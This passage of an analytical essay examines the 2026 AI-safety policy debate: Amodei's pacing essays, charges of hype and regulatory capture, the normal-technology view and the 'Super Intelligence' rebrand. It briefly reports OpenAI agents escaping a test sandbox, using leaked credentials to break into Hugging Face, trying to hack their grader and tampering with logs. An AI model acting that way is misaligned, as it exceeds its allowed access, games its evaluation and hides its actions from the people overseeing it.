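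Almost anyone can also say a bill is not surgical enough. Mowshowitz says Anthropic used this kind of argument against "remarkably surgical" proposals, including SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Without an agreed measure of how narrow a law should be, people can use the third rule to oppose a bill as easily as to improve it.

### How Amodei's requests grew

Amodei asked for much more as 2026 went on. He followed the January essay with *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November.

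| 2026 | What Amodei asked for | What he wrote about slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| January | Transparency laws and export controls on chips | Stopping or substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable" |
| June | Mandatory outside testing, and government power to block a model's release | Tougher measures may become necessary, perhaps fairly soon |
| September | Outside evaluators inside each leading company, then coordinated limits on the rate of progress | "We must slow the pace" |
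| November | A federal law that includes a speed limit on AI improving AI | Stopping or pausing is "infeasible and undesirable" |

In June Amodei compared the most capable models to airplanes, which regulators can ground. Under his proposal, outside experts would test the largest models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could worsen these dangers. He wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and gave as his main example Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* credits Amodei with departing markedly from the industry's position, but objects that he would exclude much of the world from writing the rules.

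Quartz (2026) reported in early June that others at Anthropic, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark compared AI to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The employees' statement asking for tools to slow AI down, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July and now lists 1,386 signatories.

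Amodei gave two reasons for going further in September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

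He now wanted pacing, slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety measures can keep up. Anthropic committed to the first step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The next steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him the same day.

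Amodei's position did change, but by less than the titles suggest. In January he had argued that if one company stopped, others would carry on, and that if all the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw room only for a "slight moderation" by democracies, if export controls on chips held their rivals back. In September he was still worried about authoritarian rivals, and said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But he had given up much of his pessimism about coordination. His January confidence that nobody could substantially slow AI was a sweeping prediction that fitted poorly with his own rule about acknowledging uncertainty.

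Anthropic's position on state laws also changed. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which outlined the company's June proposal, left states free to regulate matters outside the safety functions that a federal law would cover. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on that but considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

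### Whether evidence or politics set the requests

In Amodei's defence, he did what he had promised. He said in January that stronger evidence would justify stronger rules, and within eight months he had cited new evidence and asked for them. His earlier restraint may also have made him more persuasive, since people have reason to pay attention when someone who resisted a slowdown for years changes his mind.

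In June, however, he gave a less flattering explanation. He wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data collection "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He also said that nobody had known what form the dangers would take, so even a willing government would have struggled to write good rules. Both explanations can be true. But if politics helped limit his requests, a legislator who judged the danger by what Anthropic asked for would have underestimated it, which is MIRI's complaint about softened claims.

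Waiting for evidence also takes time that Amodei thinks the world may not have. He complained in June that Congress can take several years to act. If it took two, a law he requested in September 2026 would pass in September 2028, at least a year after the date by which he feared an AI swarm could take over the internet. To have a law in force by that date, he would have had to request it by September 2025 at the latest, before he wrote any of these essays. Governments can move faster in an emergency, but on his timeline they would still have little time.

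Amodei says a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well, so he denies that its supporters were simply right earlier. In his view, models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people in any significant way, and studying their safety would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

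That is a good argument about laboratory research, but the pause letter also asked for regulators, auditors and rules on liability. Governments could have started on all of these without a pause in training and without knowing how a later model would misbehave. Amodei now says that government action is at least a year behind. The letter's supporters therefore have a stronger claim to have been right about institutions than about the six-month pause. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, whose institute organised the letter, welcomed the new calls for pacing in September but wanted practical solutions.

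It is also not clear that sober argument caused the change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* credits a series of incidents and "stark new warnings from AI researchers". According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry a few days before the September essay and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei cites the incident and the faster progress as his reasons, and does not say whether such warnings affected his decision.

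### Tone and demand are separate choices

Amodei combines advice about how to speak with advice about how much to ask for, but a speaker can follow either one without the other. The one-sentence statement of May 2023, which Amodei signed, mentioned extinction but proposed no particular law. The employees kept their July 2026 statement calm throughout, but they asked for tools that could one day let governments slow the whole industry.

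A calm warning can also be explicit. Amodei's heading for the danger of AI taking over is "autonomy risks". Mowshowitz thinks this makes the danger easy to ignore for readers who would rather not listen, and writes that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying". A writer could state plainly that most people might die, give a probability and explain the doubts about it. That would satisfy the rule about uncertainty and much of MIRI's demand for candour.

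In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants far more than Amodei does, but he writes in a measured tone, with estimates, footnotes and warnings about uncertainty. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

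He also estimates how much delay Amodei's latest requests would cause. Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. In Lifland's model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would cause a delay of about two weeks if it continued. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

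In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Two months is between a twelfth and a sixth of that. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain, and Amodei would let a government agency extend the wait substantially and block dangerous models. Still, the waiting period he proposes would provide only a small part of the time he thinks researchers need.

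## The case that the warnings are hype, a distraction or self-serving

Amodei sells the technology he warns about, so people reasonably ask what he gains by frightening them. This suspicion predates his essays and applies to many others who give similar warnings. Critics make three separate accusations but often treat them as one.

| Criticism | Claim | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|---|
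| Distraction | Talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now | Concern about present harms, or action on them, falls as talk of catastrophe rises |
| Marketing | Saying that a product could end the world advertises its power | Sellers play up the danger, and the product can do much less than the warning implies |
| Regulatory capture | Leading companies use fear to win rules that hurt their rivals | The companies lobby for rules that cost competitors more than themselves |

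A person can accept one of these criticisms and reject the others. Warnings could distract legislators even if everyone who gives them is sincere, and a company could profit from an accurate warning.

### Distraction from present harms

The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause drew an angry reply from researchers whose work it cited, PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) supported some of the letter's requests, such as systems for telling real images and text from synthetic ones, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed those requests.

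They listed harms that the letter left out: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the people affected to have a say, including immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what the systems produce.

Gebru and colleagues also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" may lead people to hold the machine responsible for what its makers chose to build and release. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, makes a similar complaint about the coverage of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Reporters wrote of "rogue agency" and of breakouts from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Sinha thinks such metaphors misdirect public concern and derail regulation.

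The incident would still be serious if it were described in better words. By Sinha's own account, the agents got past the barriers around their test, used leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and tampered with the logs. OpenAI is responsible whether or not anyone calls the agents rogue, and someone still has to stop it from happening again.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained in May 2023 about "sci-fi" presented as science, and pointed out that experts had spent years warning about risks that were already real. The journal *Nature* joined the critics in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

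Price and Connelly (2023), who have each served as director or academic director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*. They called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, and noted that the dangers are connected. For example, if algorithms that keep people hooked on their phones are damaging mental health, society will be worse at handling every other threat. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both present harms and doomsday risks.

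This reply works better for individuals than for institutions. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on superintelligence, it has six left for other AI issues. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. A pandemic was still under way, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change had very likely begun to do catastrophic damage.

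Price and Connelly's stronger argument is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly suggest that the acceptable risk for AI that could kill everyone should be no higher than in commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. They doubt that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to rule out a risk of that size.

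That is a good reason for a scientific journal not to dismiss the subject, but it doesn't settle how a legislator should divide a budget between a catastrophe that may never happen and a harm that particular people are suffering now.

There is little evidence that this trade-off occurs. Sinha writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the debate in September 2026, and counts at least one such episode a year since the pause letter. This shows that catastrophe can dominate the news for a few weeks, but not that present harms would otherwise have received that coverage. In the most direct test, an experiment covered in the section on messages, reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about immediate harms.

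The two camps also want some of the same laws. The people who signed the pause letter wanted developers to be liable for harm, and Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to answer for what their products do. Gebru and colleagues also wanted developers to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and an inspector looking for dangerous abilities could use much of that information. The distraction argument is stronger when the remedies differ, as when a government pays to test models for bioweapons knowledge and has no staff left to investigate biased hiring software.

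### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product and repeats them as warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* takes the term from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta, Facebook's owner, has a "mind-control ray". Meta benefits when investors believe its advertisements are irresistible, so a critic who denounces it for controlling people's minds supports its sales pitch. A better criticism might be that the advertisements don't work very well.

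Vice applied the idea to AI in a podcast with Vinsel. The introduction said that people tend to predict ruin "when they're selling something". A company that warns its next model might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the model will be extraordinarily capable. According to an essay on hype in Tech Policy Press, an American policy magazine, many investors urge founders to paint the most ambitious picture they can. The essay adds that people who hype a product are not necessarily lying, because they may not care whether what they say is true.

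Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the salesmanship to the field's name. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal, partly to distinguish their work from the rival field of cybernetics. Bender argues that the term still lumps together unrelated technologies, from chess programs to systems that predict the shapes of proteins, so success in one makes the others look more impressive. Someone who hears that "AI" has made a discovery in biology may then find a chatbot company's claims about its product more believable.

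Criti-hype is mainly a mistake that critics make. The accusation that the warnings are marketing goes further, because it depends on the assumptions that sellers gain from the fear and that their claims are false. These two assumptions can be checked separately.

Fear probably appeals to some investors, but it is a strange way to win customers. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its accounts will not be reassured if the maker admits that it may not be able to control the agent. If talk of doom were reliably good for sales, Jensen Huang would have a reason to join in, since he heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need, and has as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone. Yet he played down the risks at a public event in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which was relaying a Bloomberg report.

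Anthropic's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks" in its share prospectus is poor evidence for either side. Companies selling shares must disclose serious risks, and investors may sue if a company leaves one out. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to mention dangers that managers consider remote.

The second part, that the products can't do what the warnings imply, has become harder to defend. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues could call powerful digital minds imaginary and point to a chatbot that made things up. By 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and expect AI to keep improving quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan are skeptics of industry claims who wrote the bestseller *AI Snake Oil*.

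Superintelligence is still a forecast. Outsiders can test a claim that an existing model can find security flaws, but they can't test a claim that superintelligence is two years away until those two years have passed. Investors and legislators should discount such forecasts more heavily when they come from someone raising money.

### Fear and favourable rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles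 Make It a White House Target*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman defended the company and that Amodei rebutted the charge by aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance. This agreement does not directly answer Sacks's charge, since a company can support a government's aims and still want rules that hurt its competitors.

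Regulatory capture could work through the cost of obeying a law. If a law required every AI company to spend $5 million a year on safety reports, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while a startup with $20 million would spend a quarter. The large company might welcome such a law even if the reports did nothing for safety. But if the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the startup would spend nothing and the large company would gain no advantage over it.

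Anthropic helped craft laws in California and New York that exempt smaller companies, so the charge that these laws harm startups is weak. Sacks has a better case about the combined effect of many state laws, because a company that outgrows the exemptions may face different duties in each state. Legislators could also narrow the exemptions later.

Companies' private requests to legislators have been more mixed. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. *TIME* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk, a label that would have brought stricter duties. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, in 2024. Anthropic first asked for amendments that would weaken the bill's enforcement, then wrote that the amended version's benefits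 probably outweighed its drawbacks.

This lobbying looks self-interested, but it is mostly not regulatory capture, in which a company would push for demanding rules to burden its rivals. OpenAI asked for strict rules in general but resisted particular ones that would have applied to it, as a company might if it wanted to look responsible and avoid the expense of compliance. Campaigners and critics of the industry both have reason to compare what a company says about danger with the amendments it requests.

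### Sacks's challenge to slow down

The charge changed in September 2026, when Amodei called for coordinated limits on progress. He suggested that the government exempt Anthropic and its competitors from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rival companies, so that they could discuss how to slow down. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sacks's view that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for the companies to agree not to build it. Sacks said they wanted the exemption "so you can form a cartel".

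Sacks would rely on market pressure and product liability, which legally requires manufacturers to pay for the damage their defective products cause. He told Bloomberg, according to ifeng, that safety was a basic obligation and that the companies seemed to be bargaining with the government over it. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil or even criminal cases. Gebru and colleagues, whose politics are very different, had reached a similar view of responsibility.

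Sacks's suspicion about the antitrust exemption is reasonable. He calls OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, meaning that together they dominate the market. If they agreed to hold back new models, they could save on development and keep selling their current ones. If the government also had to approve new models, newcomers would face a process that the two leaders had helped design. An exemption would be safer if it covered only discussions of safety, barred any discussion of prices and let regulators attend.

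But under Sacks's alternative, companies that "agree" not to build something may break the law he refuses to relax. A company that slows down alone avoids that problem but loses ground to those that carry on. A leading company would want limits that also held back the companies catching up with it, whether it was purely selfish or sincerely worried about a race, so its motive can't be judged from the request alone.

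Product liability also has a gap, because it works only when the victims can sue and the company can pay. Nobody could sue if everyone died, and a company with $100 billion in assets facing a $1 trillion claim would leave 90% of the damage uncompensated. The threat of being sued would therefore not make the company take the full danger into account.

In the days that followed, Sacks said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). But he accepted limited rules on transparency and audits, if the auditors were truly independent of the companies. He had already questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He opposes an industry-wide slowdown and a system of approvals, but his position on audits is fairly close to what Amodei asked for.

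### Why believers keep building

In 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* had made much the same challenge, arguing that if industry leaders really thought their current or next systems might wipe everyone out, they should immediately close their data centres and hand everything over to governments. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* later reported Vance's remark and added that nobody seemed willing to slow down.

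A company's decision to continue doesn't prove that it is lying. Its managers may think, as Amodei did in January, that others would carry on without them. This reason is coherent but also very convenient, because every company in the race can give it indefinitely. Outsiders can learn more from the measures that a company can take alone, at its own expense.

By that standard the companies have done a little. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, Altman said two days after Constantin reported Sacks's challenge that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he stressed that this did not mean stopping. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait and put off a training run. Neither company received an antitrust exemption in return, which is some evidence that the warnings were more than a bargaining position. But Lifland expects Anthropic's measures to cause only a short delay,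 which a company could easily accept for the sake of its reputation.

### Warners with nothing to sell

One supporter of the pause letter, Elon Musk, did have an obvious commercial interest. PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and he announced a competing company four months after signing. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have given him time to catch up.

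That is a fair reason to doubt Musk's motives, but it doesn't explain why Bengio signed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Many professors signed the statement on extinction, and the treaty MIRI wants would close down much of the industry. Marketing and regulatory capture might explain all the warnings if only AI companies were giving them, but they can't explain warnings from people who have no share in the profits.

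Some of these people have other interests. Gebru and colleagues described many academics as financially beholden to Silicon Valley. Charities can raise money from alarm, and authors can use it to sell books. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, and Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). If somebody proved this, Coxon would no longer count as an independent witness.

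The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too, so a legislator who asks about motives should ask about everyone's. Lee notes that Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Huang's company would sell fewer chips if training slowed. Schneier on Security (2023) described a debate full of factions, some motivated by revenue and others by national security, that present their own view as the only sensible one.

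### When motive matters

A self-interested warning can still be true. A plumber who warns that a pipe is about to burst will earn money from the repair, but the homeowner can check the pipe. If nobody else can check it, the plumber's motive affects how much weight to give the warning.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company would issue a warning whatever its tests found, its warning carries no information and the estimate should stay at 10%. If the company would warn 90% of the time about a dangerous model and 60% of the time about a safe one, its warning should raise the estimate to about 14%. If an outside tester would warn 90% of the time about a dangerous model and 10% of the time about a safe one, the tester's warning should raise it to 50%. Bias can make a company's warning worthless, but the warning should lower the estimate only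 if the company warns more often about safe models than about dangerous ones.

Donations, share ownership, lobbying records and the cost of a company's own precautions are evidence about motive. Evidence about whether a model is dangerous comes from how it behaves in tests and in use, and from whether outsiders can reproduce the results. Price and Connelly advise decision-makers to filter out attacks on the character of someone giving a warning unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. Such attacks often do bear on credibility when a company describes an unreleased model that nobody else can examine. Sacks's question about METR is more useful than his claim of fear-mongering, because an independent evaluator would let the public rely less on Anthropic's word.

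### AI as transformative, without a plan built on superintelligence

People can distrust the warnings and still think AI is powerful and important. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are still "normal" in their sense. They rejected both utopian and dystopian visions of AI as something like a separate species. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) objects to calling AI normal at all.

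In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan developed this into a position for policymakers and announced a non-profit to research it. Their chart plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks, which are the slow human and organisational changes that have to happen before a new ability affects everyday life.

Many heads of AI companies take AI's power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics share this outlook and rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities to keep people safe. People with the opposite outlook want to fit AI into existing professions and rules. They understand what holds technology back, but they can end up defending the status quo for its own sake. Kapoor and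 colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues say they take both the benefits and the risks of AI seriously. They accept the sceptics' point that clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers new drugs, which weakens some enthusiasts' claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. But they also ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. To reduce risk, they want many defences in addition to making the models themselves behave well. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping AI out of the wrong hands.

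Their disagreement with Amodei and MIRI depends partly on whether AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they think most tests focus on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This doesn't contradict Amodei's claim that AI is already speeding up the work, since a system can write a lot of code without being able to choose a good research question. The result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the exercise with newer ones.

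The argument from bottlenecks is most convincing for medicine, education and jobs, where people decide whether and how to adopt AI. It is less reassuring about systems that act without permission. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to get into its servers. Resilience could help here, because the agents used leaked credentials, which a company can cancel or protect better. MIRI would answer that such defences will fail against a machine far more capable than the people who designed them. Kapoor and colleagues have not disproved this, but many of the measures they favour, such as stronger computer security, would be useful even if nobody builds superintelligence.

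## Superintelligence as a promise, and the charge that it is a religion

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that intelligence alone can overcome slow trials, cautious institutions and human habits. Enthusiasts for superintelligence think it can overcome most of these obstacles and so end most disease and poverty. About 60 million people die each year. If a machine could work out how to prevent most of those deaths, a great many people would die for each year it was delayed.

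### An end to disease and scarcity

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought this idea to a wide audience. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. He expected the "singularity", a period of change so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly, in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil expects people to merge with superintelligence rather than live under it. They would connect their brains to computers and eventually copy their minds into them, and tiny robots in the bloodstream would repair their ageing bodies.

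Kurzweil argues that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps to build the next. In a 2001 essay, he estimated that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. If we count each decade at its final rate, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

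Computing power per dollar has grown roughly like this, but progress in general is much harder to measure. In medicine, one important trend ran the other way. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even as computers became vastly cheaper.

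In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that powerful AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He accepted that cells take time to grow, that experiments need data and that laws slow things down. But he thought a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that millions of AI systems could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often.

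Amodei thought this could prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. In *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, Losey welcomed the promise of cures for depression and post-traumatic stress from someone previously known for a cautious, even gloomy, outlook. Amodei was less confident about ending poverty, because intelligence can't simply remove corruption. In his "dream scenario", developing economies would grow by 20% a year and be about six times as large after a decade.

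In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Sam Altman made the change sound closer and more comfortable. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He thought robots that could do useful physical work might arrive in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, though people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich fast enough to consider policies that nobody could afford before.

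Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate about Altman's essay on social media, and pointed to new research suggesting that he might be right about AI beginning to improve itself. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman did say that researchers must first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want, but he said little about what would happen if they failed.

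Some enthusiasts go further and treat delay as a moral wrong. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) counts him among the techno-optimists and quotes his description of AI as a "universal problem solver".

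This argument leaves out the lives that delay might save. If superintelligence ended all deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would result in about 60 million more deaths. If it might instead kill all 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk would add 80 million expected deaths. The delay would then save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, a reduction of more than 0.375 points would be enough. An enthusiast and a campaigner for a pause could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about whether researchers would use the extra year well.

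### How the promise became an official name

President Trump complained about the name "artificial intelligence" in July 2025, saying the technology was "pure genius", not artificial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that he tried out "supreme intelligence" that December. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would use "Super Intelligence" instead, and that he hoped the world's would too.

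A week later Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the terms for AI throughout the executive branch. Its stated reasons are that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" and that government language should reflect the "limitless opportunities" for the American people. The same day, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House.

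The order applies the name to everything that existing federal law defines as AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that recommends films therefore counts as Super Intelligence, although it isn't superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress. The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants.

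The White House also framed the promise in more national terms than Kurzweil, Altman or Amodei had. Its website for the initiative, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, promises Americans "a new golden age" in which they will flourish and technology will advance, and presents developing the technology as a race that the United States intends to win. Hendrix quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins." A cure for cancer would help people in every country, whereas in a race other countries' progress counts as a loss. Talking this way will make it harder for the government to agree with those countries on a slower pace.

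Political and business leaders had a more practical reason to rebrand AI, according to the Axios article *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026). They feared that public anger about AI and data centres would hold the industry back. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Some company representatives said they would use the new term when dealing with the government, but others didn't expect it to catch on elsewhere.

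So far the public hasn't adopted the term "super intelligence". When Trump asked users of Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", Stanciuc reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. But the voters had chosen to follow Trump, and "artificial intelligence" was not an option. When the pollster YouGov asked Americans which was the better term, Lawler reports, 53% chose "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence". Americans in all 50 states also searched Google more often for "artificial intelligence" than for "super intelligence" in the month before EconoTimes published *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026), though searches may show little more than habit.

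The new name could make people more worried. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dube says that if "artificial" frightens people, "super" seems "far more worrisome". That is an expert's guess. Pollsters could test it by asking one group how worried they are about "artificial intelligence" and a similar group about "super intelligence". Asking people which name they prefer would not test it.

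On 30 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to keep calling the technology "artificial intelligence" in the state. He joked in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) that "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House". He also signed laws on AI at work, including one that stops employers from relying on AI alone to dismiss or discipline someone. In October Trump said he would treat anyone who refused the new term as an "ENEMY", but did not explain what that meant.

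Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies mostly complied but were still mixing "Super Intelligence" and "AI" in December. A State Department page called an international supply-chain agreement its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. In October, another federal site, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, still had links to "AI Education" and a "Presidential AI Challenge".

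The president's broad use of "superintelligence" could cause trouble for anyone trying to regulate superintelligent systems. Giella reports that Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in the same week, and a voter used to the government's vocabulary might think he wanted to ban chatbots. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said Congress would use "SI" only for a language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". A law would cover millions of systems under the president's definition but a handful at most under Lieu's.

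### Where the comparison with religion comes from

In Ken MacLeod's science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when God will take the faithful up to heaven before the world's final troubles. MacLeod's joke was that programmers had found a version of the Rapture for people who didn't believe in God.

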